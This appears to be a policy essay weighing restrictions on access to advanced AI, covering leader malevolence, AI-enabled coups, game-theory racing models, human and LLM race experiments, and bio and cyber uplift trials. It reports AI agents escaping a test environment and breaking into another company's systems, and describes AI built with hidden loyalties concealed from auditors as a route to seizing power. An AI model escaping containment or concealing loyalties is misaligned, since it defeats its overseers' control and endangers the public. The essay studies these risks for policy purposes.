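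Governments can avoid judging intentions by using a proxy such as nationality. The American rule on remote computing, for example, depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Officials can usually establish this, but it doesn't show whether the company is dangerous. Justifying the rule on safety grounds therefore requires evidence that companies in the listed countries are more likely than companies elsewhere to cause harm with AI. A nationality test would deny computing power to a Chinese firm designing cancer drugs as well as one designing weapons, while a terrorist group in an unlisted country might face no restriction. Nationality may be a reasonable proxy for military rivalry, but that is a different reason to restrict access.

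### Malevolence among the powerful

Keeping AI from dangerous outsiders does less good if the people who keep access are dangerous too. Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people, meaning those with very high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism or sadism, often rise to power. They think such a person in charge of an advanced AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs, which would increase the risk of accidents as well as misuse.

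Althaus and Baumann's most vivid evidence is a list of dictators, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot. The list shows that malevolent people can gain enormous power, but not how often they do, because it leaves out those who failed. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good, and that political instability and extremist ideology may explain atrocities better than personality does.

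They also cite research on business leaders. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) examined 203 professionals whose companies had chosen them for management training. Babiak and colleagues described the existing evidence as a handful of small studies, anecdotes and speculation. Few companies cooperate with such research, so a sample from those that did may not represent managers in general.

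Later studies found a small link between malevolent traits and becoming a leader. A 2019 analysis of 92 datasets by Karen Landay, P. D. Harms and Marcus Credé found correlations that Medical News Today described as weak. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms said that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become business leaders. They still found it worrying that companies did not screen such people out, at least among men. Part of the link may come from traits that are not malevolent. *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders, but that their extraversion could explain this.

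The best test measures personality first and power later, because power itself can make people behave worse. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, did this in two studies of 457 and 214 people, who took personality tests as students and reported how much power they had at work about 14 years later. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on power. For disagreeableness, the effect was 0.05 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Disagreeable people gained power by intimidating others but lost about as much by being less generous.

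This is good evidence that nastiness doesn't generally help people get ahead at work. It is weaker evidence about the few people at the top of governments and AI companies. Selfishness in ordinary employees is also much milder than the sadism that Althaus and Baumann have in mind, and the margin of error includes a small effect like the one in the 2019 analysis. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, though he suspected that disagreeable politicians would struggle to keep their allies.

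Actors given access could be dangerous even if malevolent people are no more common among the powerful than elsewhere. If 1% of people have strongly malevolent traits, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one. A well-meaning insider could also cause a disaster. An employee who thinks their company has become too powerful might publish its model's weights so that everyone can benefit, and terrorists could then download them.

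### Restricted access and seizures of power

How much harm one bad leader can do depends on how many other people have to cooperate. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and some of these people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle, and a restriction that limited such AI to very few people could make it easier to seize power.

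*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems loyal to one person. A company's chief executive could build secret loyalties into AI systems that the government or army later uses. Or senior figures in an AI project or government could have exclusive access to systems with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

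Exclusive access makes the other two routes easier. A chief executive could use advanced AI to hide a secret loyalty so well that outsiders could not find it, and a head of state could ask AI which systems would help with a coup and where the constitution is weakest. The plotters would not need to control the whole army. *AI-enabled coups* notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of the rest.

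This argument rests mostly on reasoning about systems that nobody has yet used in a coup. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, gives an estimate of 10% for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. That estimate is a judgement, and it does not show how much of the risk comes from restricting access. But even a small increase in the risk could cancel a restriction's benefits. If a restriction removed a 1% chance of a terrorist catastrophe but added 2 percentage points to the chance of a lasting dictatorship, it would do more harm than good unless the catastrophe were at least twice as bad as the dictatorship.

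Rules about releasing models may miss this danger entirely, because a company's leaders can use a model they never release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* for the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York law and policy institute, calls for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models in private as well as on public releases. Accidents can also happen before release. LawAI (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all recently disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

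Supporters of restriction can reply that a few actors are easier to oversee than millions. Inspectors could visit five AI companies every month, but they could never watch everyone with a copy of a model's weights. This reply is strong if the inspectors can see how a company uses its models internally, can stop it, and are independent of whoever might seize power. A government agency that answers to the president could restrain a company's chief executive but would offer little protection against the president.

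The inspectors would also need the technical ability to find what a company had hidden. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, but auditors with weaker tools may miss a loyalty that a company used its best AI to conceal. The auditors would then need access to similarly capable AI, so more people would have it.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A country could do both and still keep these systems from terrorists, for example by giving the legislature, the courts and rival companies supervised use of a model without publishing its weights. The risk of a coup is therefore a stronger objection to leaving advanced AI with one company or government office than to vetting the people who want to use it.

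## Models and experiments on how exclusion changes racing and caution

When a government cuts a rival off from AI chips, the developers that keep access may slow down because nobody is close behind them, or speed up to make the most of their lead. The excluded rival may give up, build its own chips, or skip safety tests to keep up. The response condition holds if reactions like these do not cancel the restriction's benefit.

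Nobody can rerun the AI race with and without a restriction, so much of the evidence comes from game-theory models, which are used to work out what rational players would do under stated assumptions. The models give conflicting results, mainly because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and whether a rival that has fallen behind can still win.

### Fewer teams and longer leads

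*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

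In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), the winner gets a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is one. A loser's payoff depends on "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If enmity is 0.4, losing is 40% as bad as a disaster, so a loser gets 0.6.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The runner-up will therefore overtake if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at full safety if its lead is at least e.

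In this model, holding back a rival makes the leader more careful. For example, with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a restriction on the runner-up widened the lead to 0.3, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

Reducing the number of teams also lowers risk, because it makes it less likely that someone is close behind the leader. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which each extra actor is another chance for a mistake. The table applies Bova and colleagues' formula for average risk, assuming that teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

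| Teams | Disaster risk, enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 26% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 39% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 58% | 82% | 91% |

Cutting the field from five teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42% if enmity stays at 0.5. But a restriction may make the remaining rivals more hostile, especially if they represent two countries and one imposed the restriction on the other. If the same cut raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.5, the risk would rise slightly, from 39% to 42%.

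Bova and colleagues instead study lowering enmity by having developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that every developer valued as much as its own profits, enmity would in effect halve. With a lead of 0.1, that would cut the risk from 80% to 60% without excluding anyone.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects that succeeding would leave it worse off.

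That favours having fewer firms, but not necessarily giving each one fewer chips. In the same model, more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but they raise the risk on one side of the critical number and lower it on the other. A chip limit could therefore delay advanced AI and still make it more dangerous.

The effect of adding a competitor also depends on whether it is more careful than the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. In its summary of the work, the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy says that a government project designed for safety could encourage private competitors to behave more cautiously.

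### When holding a rival back raises the risk

The model by Armstrong and colleagues makes the strong assumption that the losers cannot cause a disaster, though a developer in second place might still deploy a dangerous system. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops this assumption and reaches a different answer. In its model, two states compete over a risky military or security technology, and one is ahead. Each chooses whether to deploy the technology before learning how to minimise its risks. Success brings an advantage over the rival, but an accident can hurt both.

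If the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so holding it back keeps the risk down. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it skimps on safety for a chance of winning. A restriction that keeps it slightly behind then makes a shared disaster more likely than if it caught up.

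An example with invented numbers shows how the effect can change direction. Suppose a state loses 100 points in a disaster, 60 if a bitter rival wins, 20 if a mild rival wins, and none if it wins itself. A state that stays out of the race is certain to lose it. A state that is level with the leader understands the technology well enough to deploy a careful version, but a state that is behind can compete only by deploying a rushed one.

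| Position and version | Wins | Loses | Causes disaster | Mild rival | Bitter rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, careful version | 48% | 50% | 2% | Deploys | Deploys |
| A little behind, rushed version | 20% | 70% | 10% | Stays out | Deploys |
| Far behind, rushed version | 1% | 89% | 10% | Stays out | Stays out |

For a bitter rival a little behind, rushing has an expected loss of 0.7 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 52 points, which is better than the certain loss of 60 if it doesn't rush. For a mild rival, rushing has an expected loss of 24 points, which is worse than the certain loss of 20. Rushing is the better choice only if losing the race means losing more than about 33 points. For a state level with its rival, if rushing raised the chance of winning only to 50% and the chance of disaster to 10%, neither type would rush.

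So a restriction that pushes a mild rival from level to a little behind lowers the risk that it causes a disaster from 2% to zero. The same restriction on a bitter rival raises the risk from 2% to 10%. A much tighter restriction that leaves the bitter rival far behind lowers the risk to zero, because gambling is no longer worthwhile. If enough chips leaked through to keep a bitter rival only a little behind, the restriction could be worse than none.

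This result is hard to apply to real countries because nobody has measured enmity on such a scale, and officials would have to know both how hostile a rival is and how close it is to deploying something dangerous. But it does show that a growing technological lead is not enough evidence that a restriction has made anyone safer.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that safety research can backfire when competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies. In the example, suppose researchers cut the chance that a rushed version causes a disaster from 10% to 4%, and the chance that it merely loses rises to 76%. The mild rival would now lose 19.2 points by rushing, so it would deploy, and the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 4%. This is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal to publish safety techniques widely, though less of one if the techniques removed nearly all the danger or the rivals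 were going to deploy anyway.

*The IAEA Solution* describes another option, a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both can want to keep this bargain without anyone enforcing it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### Racing among the labs that keep access

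Even if a restriction keeps out every reckless developer, those it admits may race one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs going through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

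A lab that develops advanced AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize and collects its profits sooner. But faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates.

Gan calculates that, with three labs, a lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 points of this, ignoring the danger to the other two labs for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. Under a common rule that set the same research share for every lab, a cut of only 0.25 points would justify the delay, because one of the labs would win the prize whatever the speed.

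| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In these figures, going from three labs to two reduces risk a great deal, but a common rule reduces it far more. The comparison assumes that the number of labs does not affect the total danger at a given speed. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, extra labs can make the others slow down. Even so, in the cases Gan calculated, total risk rises with each lab added, from one to five.

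The model assumes that racing labs would take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to spend half their computing on capability research. From those starting points, the model estimates the effect of a common rule. If full-speed development carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the chance were below about 12%, no strength of contest could reproduce the assumed racing speed, because the labs' impatience and the danger they ignore would already make them go faster.

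Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs voluntarily slows down. The other two would face the same choice if a government forced the first to slow down, so the results also suggest what such a restriction would do. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the first lab cuts its share to 10%, the others barely slow down, and the risk is still 68%.

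A small restriction on one lab could make the others speed up or slow down, depending on the size of the prize compared with the value that every surviving lab keeps. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times that value. With four labs, the prize must be more than eight times that value.

Better safety practices among the admitted labs would reduce the danger without ending the race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is an attempt at this. According to Gan, it commits each company to internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

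In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs respond to the added safety by moving faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%. The model shows that each lab would still gain as much by speeding up, but it does not represent the audits, so it cannot show whether they would catch dangerous systems.

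### Why publishing everything would end the race

Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab immediately published each discovery about AI capabilities, a breakthrough would help a lab's rivals exactly as much as the lab itself, so nobody could get ahead and the contest for the prize would disappear. The breakthrough would also make every lab's systems more dangerous at once. A lab deciding whether to speed up would then weigh the whole danger against its own impatience, the same trade-off as under the common rule.

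This seems to be a strong argument against restricting access only if labs publish their discoveries immediately and in full. If they delay, each can use its discoveries privately in the meantime, and the contest returns. In Gan's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 2.5. By the same formula, a three-month head start would raise its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to about 39%. A lab that expected such a gain would have a reason to spend more on research.

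Partial publication has a similar effect. A lab could release its older methods but keep its best ones secret, and any progress it made with the secret ones would be its own. Publishing a model's weights would not be enough either, because this need not reveal how the lab made the model or what it is working on next. If every other lab published everything, a lab that secretly held something back would have its rivals' discoveries as well as its own, so the arrangement would need a way to detect cheating.

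Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Sharing findings only among domestic labs would still require a government to keep them from foreigners. The model also leaves out misuse. Publishing every discovery might ease the race among labs but also help a terrorist group build a dangerous AI model. The result is therefore a reason to share research among competing developers, but only a weak reason to give everyone access.

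### Whether rivals would slow down anyway

A restriction adds less if the danger itself would make developers cautious. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, but more slowly than a firm's capabilities grow at full speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what is known to be safe, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk increases with the size of the gap.

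Whether the two firms race depends on how dangerous it is for AI capabilities to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, both racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down while the other races. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain.

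In the restrained outcome, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader can pause until either safety or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh do not model access restrictions, but one that slowed the follower might let the leader pause for longer. The follower's haste does no harm in their model because risk depends only on the most capable system, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a follower's rushed deployment can cause the disaster. Which assumption is better depends on the technology. For example, a second-best AI might be too weak to escape human control but still capable of starting a war if a government put it in charge of weapons.

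In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a larger possible catastrophe does not make firms more cautious. The first to deploy gets nearly everything and the loser gets almost nothing, and each player assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, so its size cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Making it larger only increases the range of cases in which players deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good.

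The two models differ in what happens after one side stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the other firm can see the pause and respond by also showing restraint. In Tan's, players expect the other side to continue, so stopping gives up the prize without avoiding the danger. Even under Tan's assumptions, waiting would protect the leader if a restriction reliably prevented the rival from deploying. But if the leader thought the rival was getting smuggled chips and might still win, it would have the same reason to hurry as before.

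Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Yet in *Racing to the Precipice*, danger increases as teams learn more about one another. Each team in that model chooses its level of safety only once, so a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners and no chance to negotiate or retaliate. Inspections that come with a restriction are therefore more likely to help if developers can respond to what the inspectors find.

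### What people did in an experimental race

Real people may not behave like the rational players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

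A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

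Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither came true. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, after people did not behave as the original model predicted. The paper is inconsistent about how this group differed. One caption reports fewer unsafe choices at 10% than at the higher risks, while the main regressions indicate more.

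The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from exploratory analysis. The main regressions used 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that a player's position had the same effect whatever happened in the previous round, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. When they let the effect vary with the previous round's choices, being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices if both players had just played safe. This association was statistically significant only when they also controlled for the player's first choice, and then only just (p = 0.048). For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the same regression's estimate associates being ahead with more unsafe choices.

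Players seemed to respond more strongly to what their opponents did. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the preregistered type of analysis. It does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both were reacting to earlier events in the race.

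The rules also make it risky to apply the result to AI developers. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the main fear about AI is an accident that harms everyone. Setbacks also applied only to players who won or tied, so those who expected to lose risked almost nothing by choosing unsafe development. That alone might make trailing players bolder. Unlike a losing player in the game, a reckless AI company in last place could still cause an accident.

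The experiment also did not exclude anyone. Players fell behind because of their own and their opponents' choices, so their position partly reflected how cautious they had already been. A direct test of the response condition would slow down one randomly chosen player in some pairs and compare both players' choices with those in the other pairs. It would also need a disaster that could cost both players their money.

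Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with language models as the players and found no common pattern. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models 73% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. People's choices also differed much more from person to person than most models' choices did from race to race.

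The effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When Pham and colleagues told it to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the rates were 63% when leading and 50% when last. Some models may not have understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These results are too sensitive to the model and its instructions to predict how an excluded company or country would react.

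## Experiments on how much AI access helps someone who intends harm

Whether AI makes an attacker more capable is easier to test than how companies race, because researchers can give AI to some people and withhold it from others. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to do the same task with either AI or ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

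Participants do a substitute for the harmful task, because researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. They might make a harmless virus, or write laboratory instructions that experts check for errors. Researchers often give participants a version of the model without its safeguards, because a determined attacker might bypass them.

Most trials compare AI with the internet alone, not with other models an attacker could use. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools of 2023. That comparison shows what several years of AI progress have added, but it overstates what a developer would achieve by withholding one model today, especially since the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones.

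### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

Two early trials found that access to AI made no statistically significant difference. In 2024, the research institute RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without AI, and OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of a group of 100 biologists and students. The models they tested are now long out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outscore 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

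Novices now gain a great deal from AI on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of hard problems relevant to biological weapons. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

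The trial had 57 participants, and only the 47 with a technical background were assigned at random. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that AI raised novices to expert level. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

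The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write instructions for producing a virus in a laboratory. The odds that the instructions were feasible were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had written feasible instructions, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group did, a probability 2.7 times as high.

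The largest public laboratory trial gave a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research group Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They all had internet access, an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions and nobody to ask for help. Of the 153, 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

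The main measure was whether people completed three core steps in making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to find a statistically significant difference.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, but probably not with the fourfold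 gain that Zhang and colleagues found on written problems. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Both trials used models from mid-2025, so the difference in their results is more likely due to the tasks than to newer technology. Someone growing cells has to handle equipment, keep samples clean and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with AI ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong materials.

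Two other sources of laboratory evidence are harder to interpret. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten staff who had never done such work. It also found no significant difference, but with so few participants it could have detected only a very large effect. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this. More determined people may have both used AI more and succeeded more often, and in Active Site's trial, heavier use did not clearly predict success.

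### Trained scientists and newer models

Since those trials, developers have released much stronger models and tested some of them with trained scientists. In one Anthropic trial, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write complete instructions for producing a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the instructions | Number | Average critical errors |
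|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better instructions than a group of six with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and all but two of the Mythos Preview group made at least four critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable. People using the older Opus 4.5 did better than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because they had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, or by chance. With groups this small, a difference of one or two errors may not mean much.

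Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release in June 2026. Seven chemists used it to plan an attack with a new chemical agent, while three others planned one using only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model helped significantly, though three people make a very weak comparison group. The plans were plausible on paper but faced problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve. In a separate biology exercise, five three-person teams each developed a plan for a catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps.

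Few developers seem to run trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

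Developers also test models without human participants, which is faster but less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes a model's biological risk as "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or do the whole job without people. OpenAI treated Astra as High after it passed the threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63% on one of these, below the 80% threshold, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%.

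That is a sensible precaution, because an attacker might get past the refusals. But it makes the score an upper limit on what the model knows, which is different from how much the model helps someone who uses it. The mid-2025 models also did very well on written tests, yet they did not clearly help novices finish laboratory work. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials could change its conclusion.

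### Hacking

A computer attack requires no laboratory work, so once a model can find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, much less depends on the user's own skill. Much of the evidence on hacking therefore comes from tests of models working alone. The studies with people can be very small. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used AI agents on practice challenges. With one participant and no comparison group, the study can show how a beginner uses such tools but not how much they help.

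Models working alone have improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best models completed 50%, and one had completed some tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. The best models still struggled with a long attack on a simulated network, which requires many steps in the right order.

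By September 2026, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had rated the previous generation, GPT-5.6, below that level.

Unrestricted access to such a model would give someone with no hacking skill an enormous advantage over using a search engine, but a much smaller one over using an open model that was nearly as good. The uplift condition is therefore easiest to meet soon after a big advance, before other developers catch up. Testing models alone also leaves out what happens after a break-in, such as collecting a ransom without getting caught.

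### Whether novices or experts gain more

A developer could keep dangerous abilities away from the general public and give them only to qualified scientists. This could work if AI mostly helps novices, but if AI mostly helps experts, the policy would give access to the people who could do the most harm with those abilities.

Whether AI helps novices or experts more depends on how one measures the gain. In an example with invented numbers, AI raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 0.1% to 0.4%, and an expert's from 10% to 15%. The novice's chance quadruples, while the expert's rises by only half. But the expert's chance rises by 5 percentage points and the novice's by only 0.3. With 1,000 malicious novices and 20 malicious experts, AI would lead on average to three extra successes among the novices and one among the experts. With 100 novices instead, the experts would account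 for more of the extra successes.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps experts more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, AI raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, Mythos 5 could also do more when the user had more expertise. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One of them warned that this could be an illusion, since people are worse at noticing mistakes outside their own field.

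Two exercises compared specialists with other biologists, all of them using AI. In the first, teams used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, though, general teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three general ones, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams were specialists.

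All these participants had PhDs, so the results suggest that AI can help a trained biologist move into a new specialty, but they are weak evidence about people with no training. When Anthropic asked its science fellows to try to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1, the model helped a good deal with the design, but graders rated the plans only marginally feasible. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

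AI seems to help novices most with tasks they can complete on paper, while trained people seem better able to turn its advice into something that works. This supports keeping AI's riskiest biological abilities from the general public, but it doesn't support treating a PhD as proof that someone is safe. A developer would also need to monitor what qualified users do after giving them access.

### Whether open models can be made safe for everyone

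Further training can remove a published model's refusals, so a developer has to assess what the model could do after a skilled attacker has altered it. If no alteration could make the model useful for weapons, there would be no need to decide who should have it.

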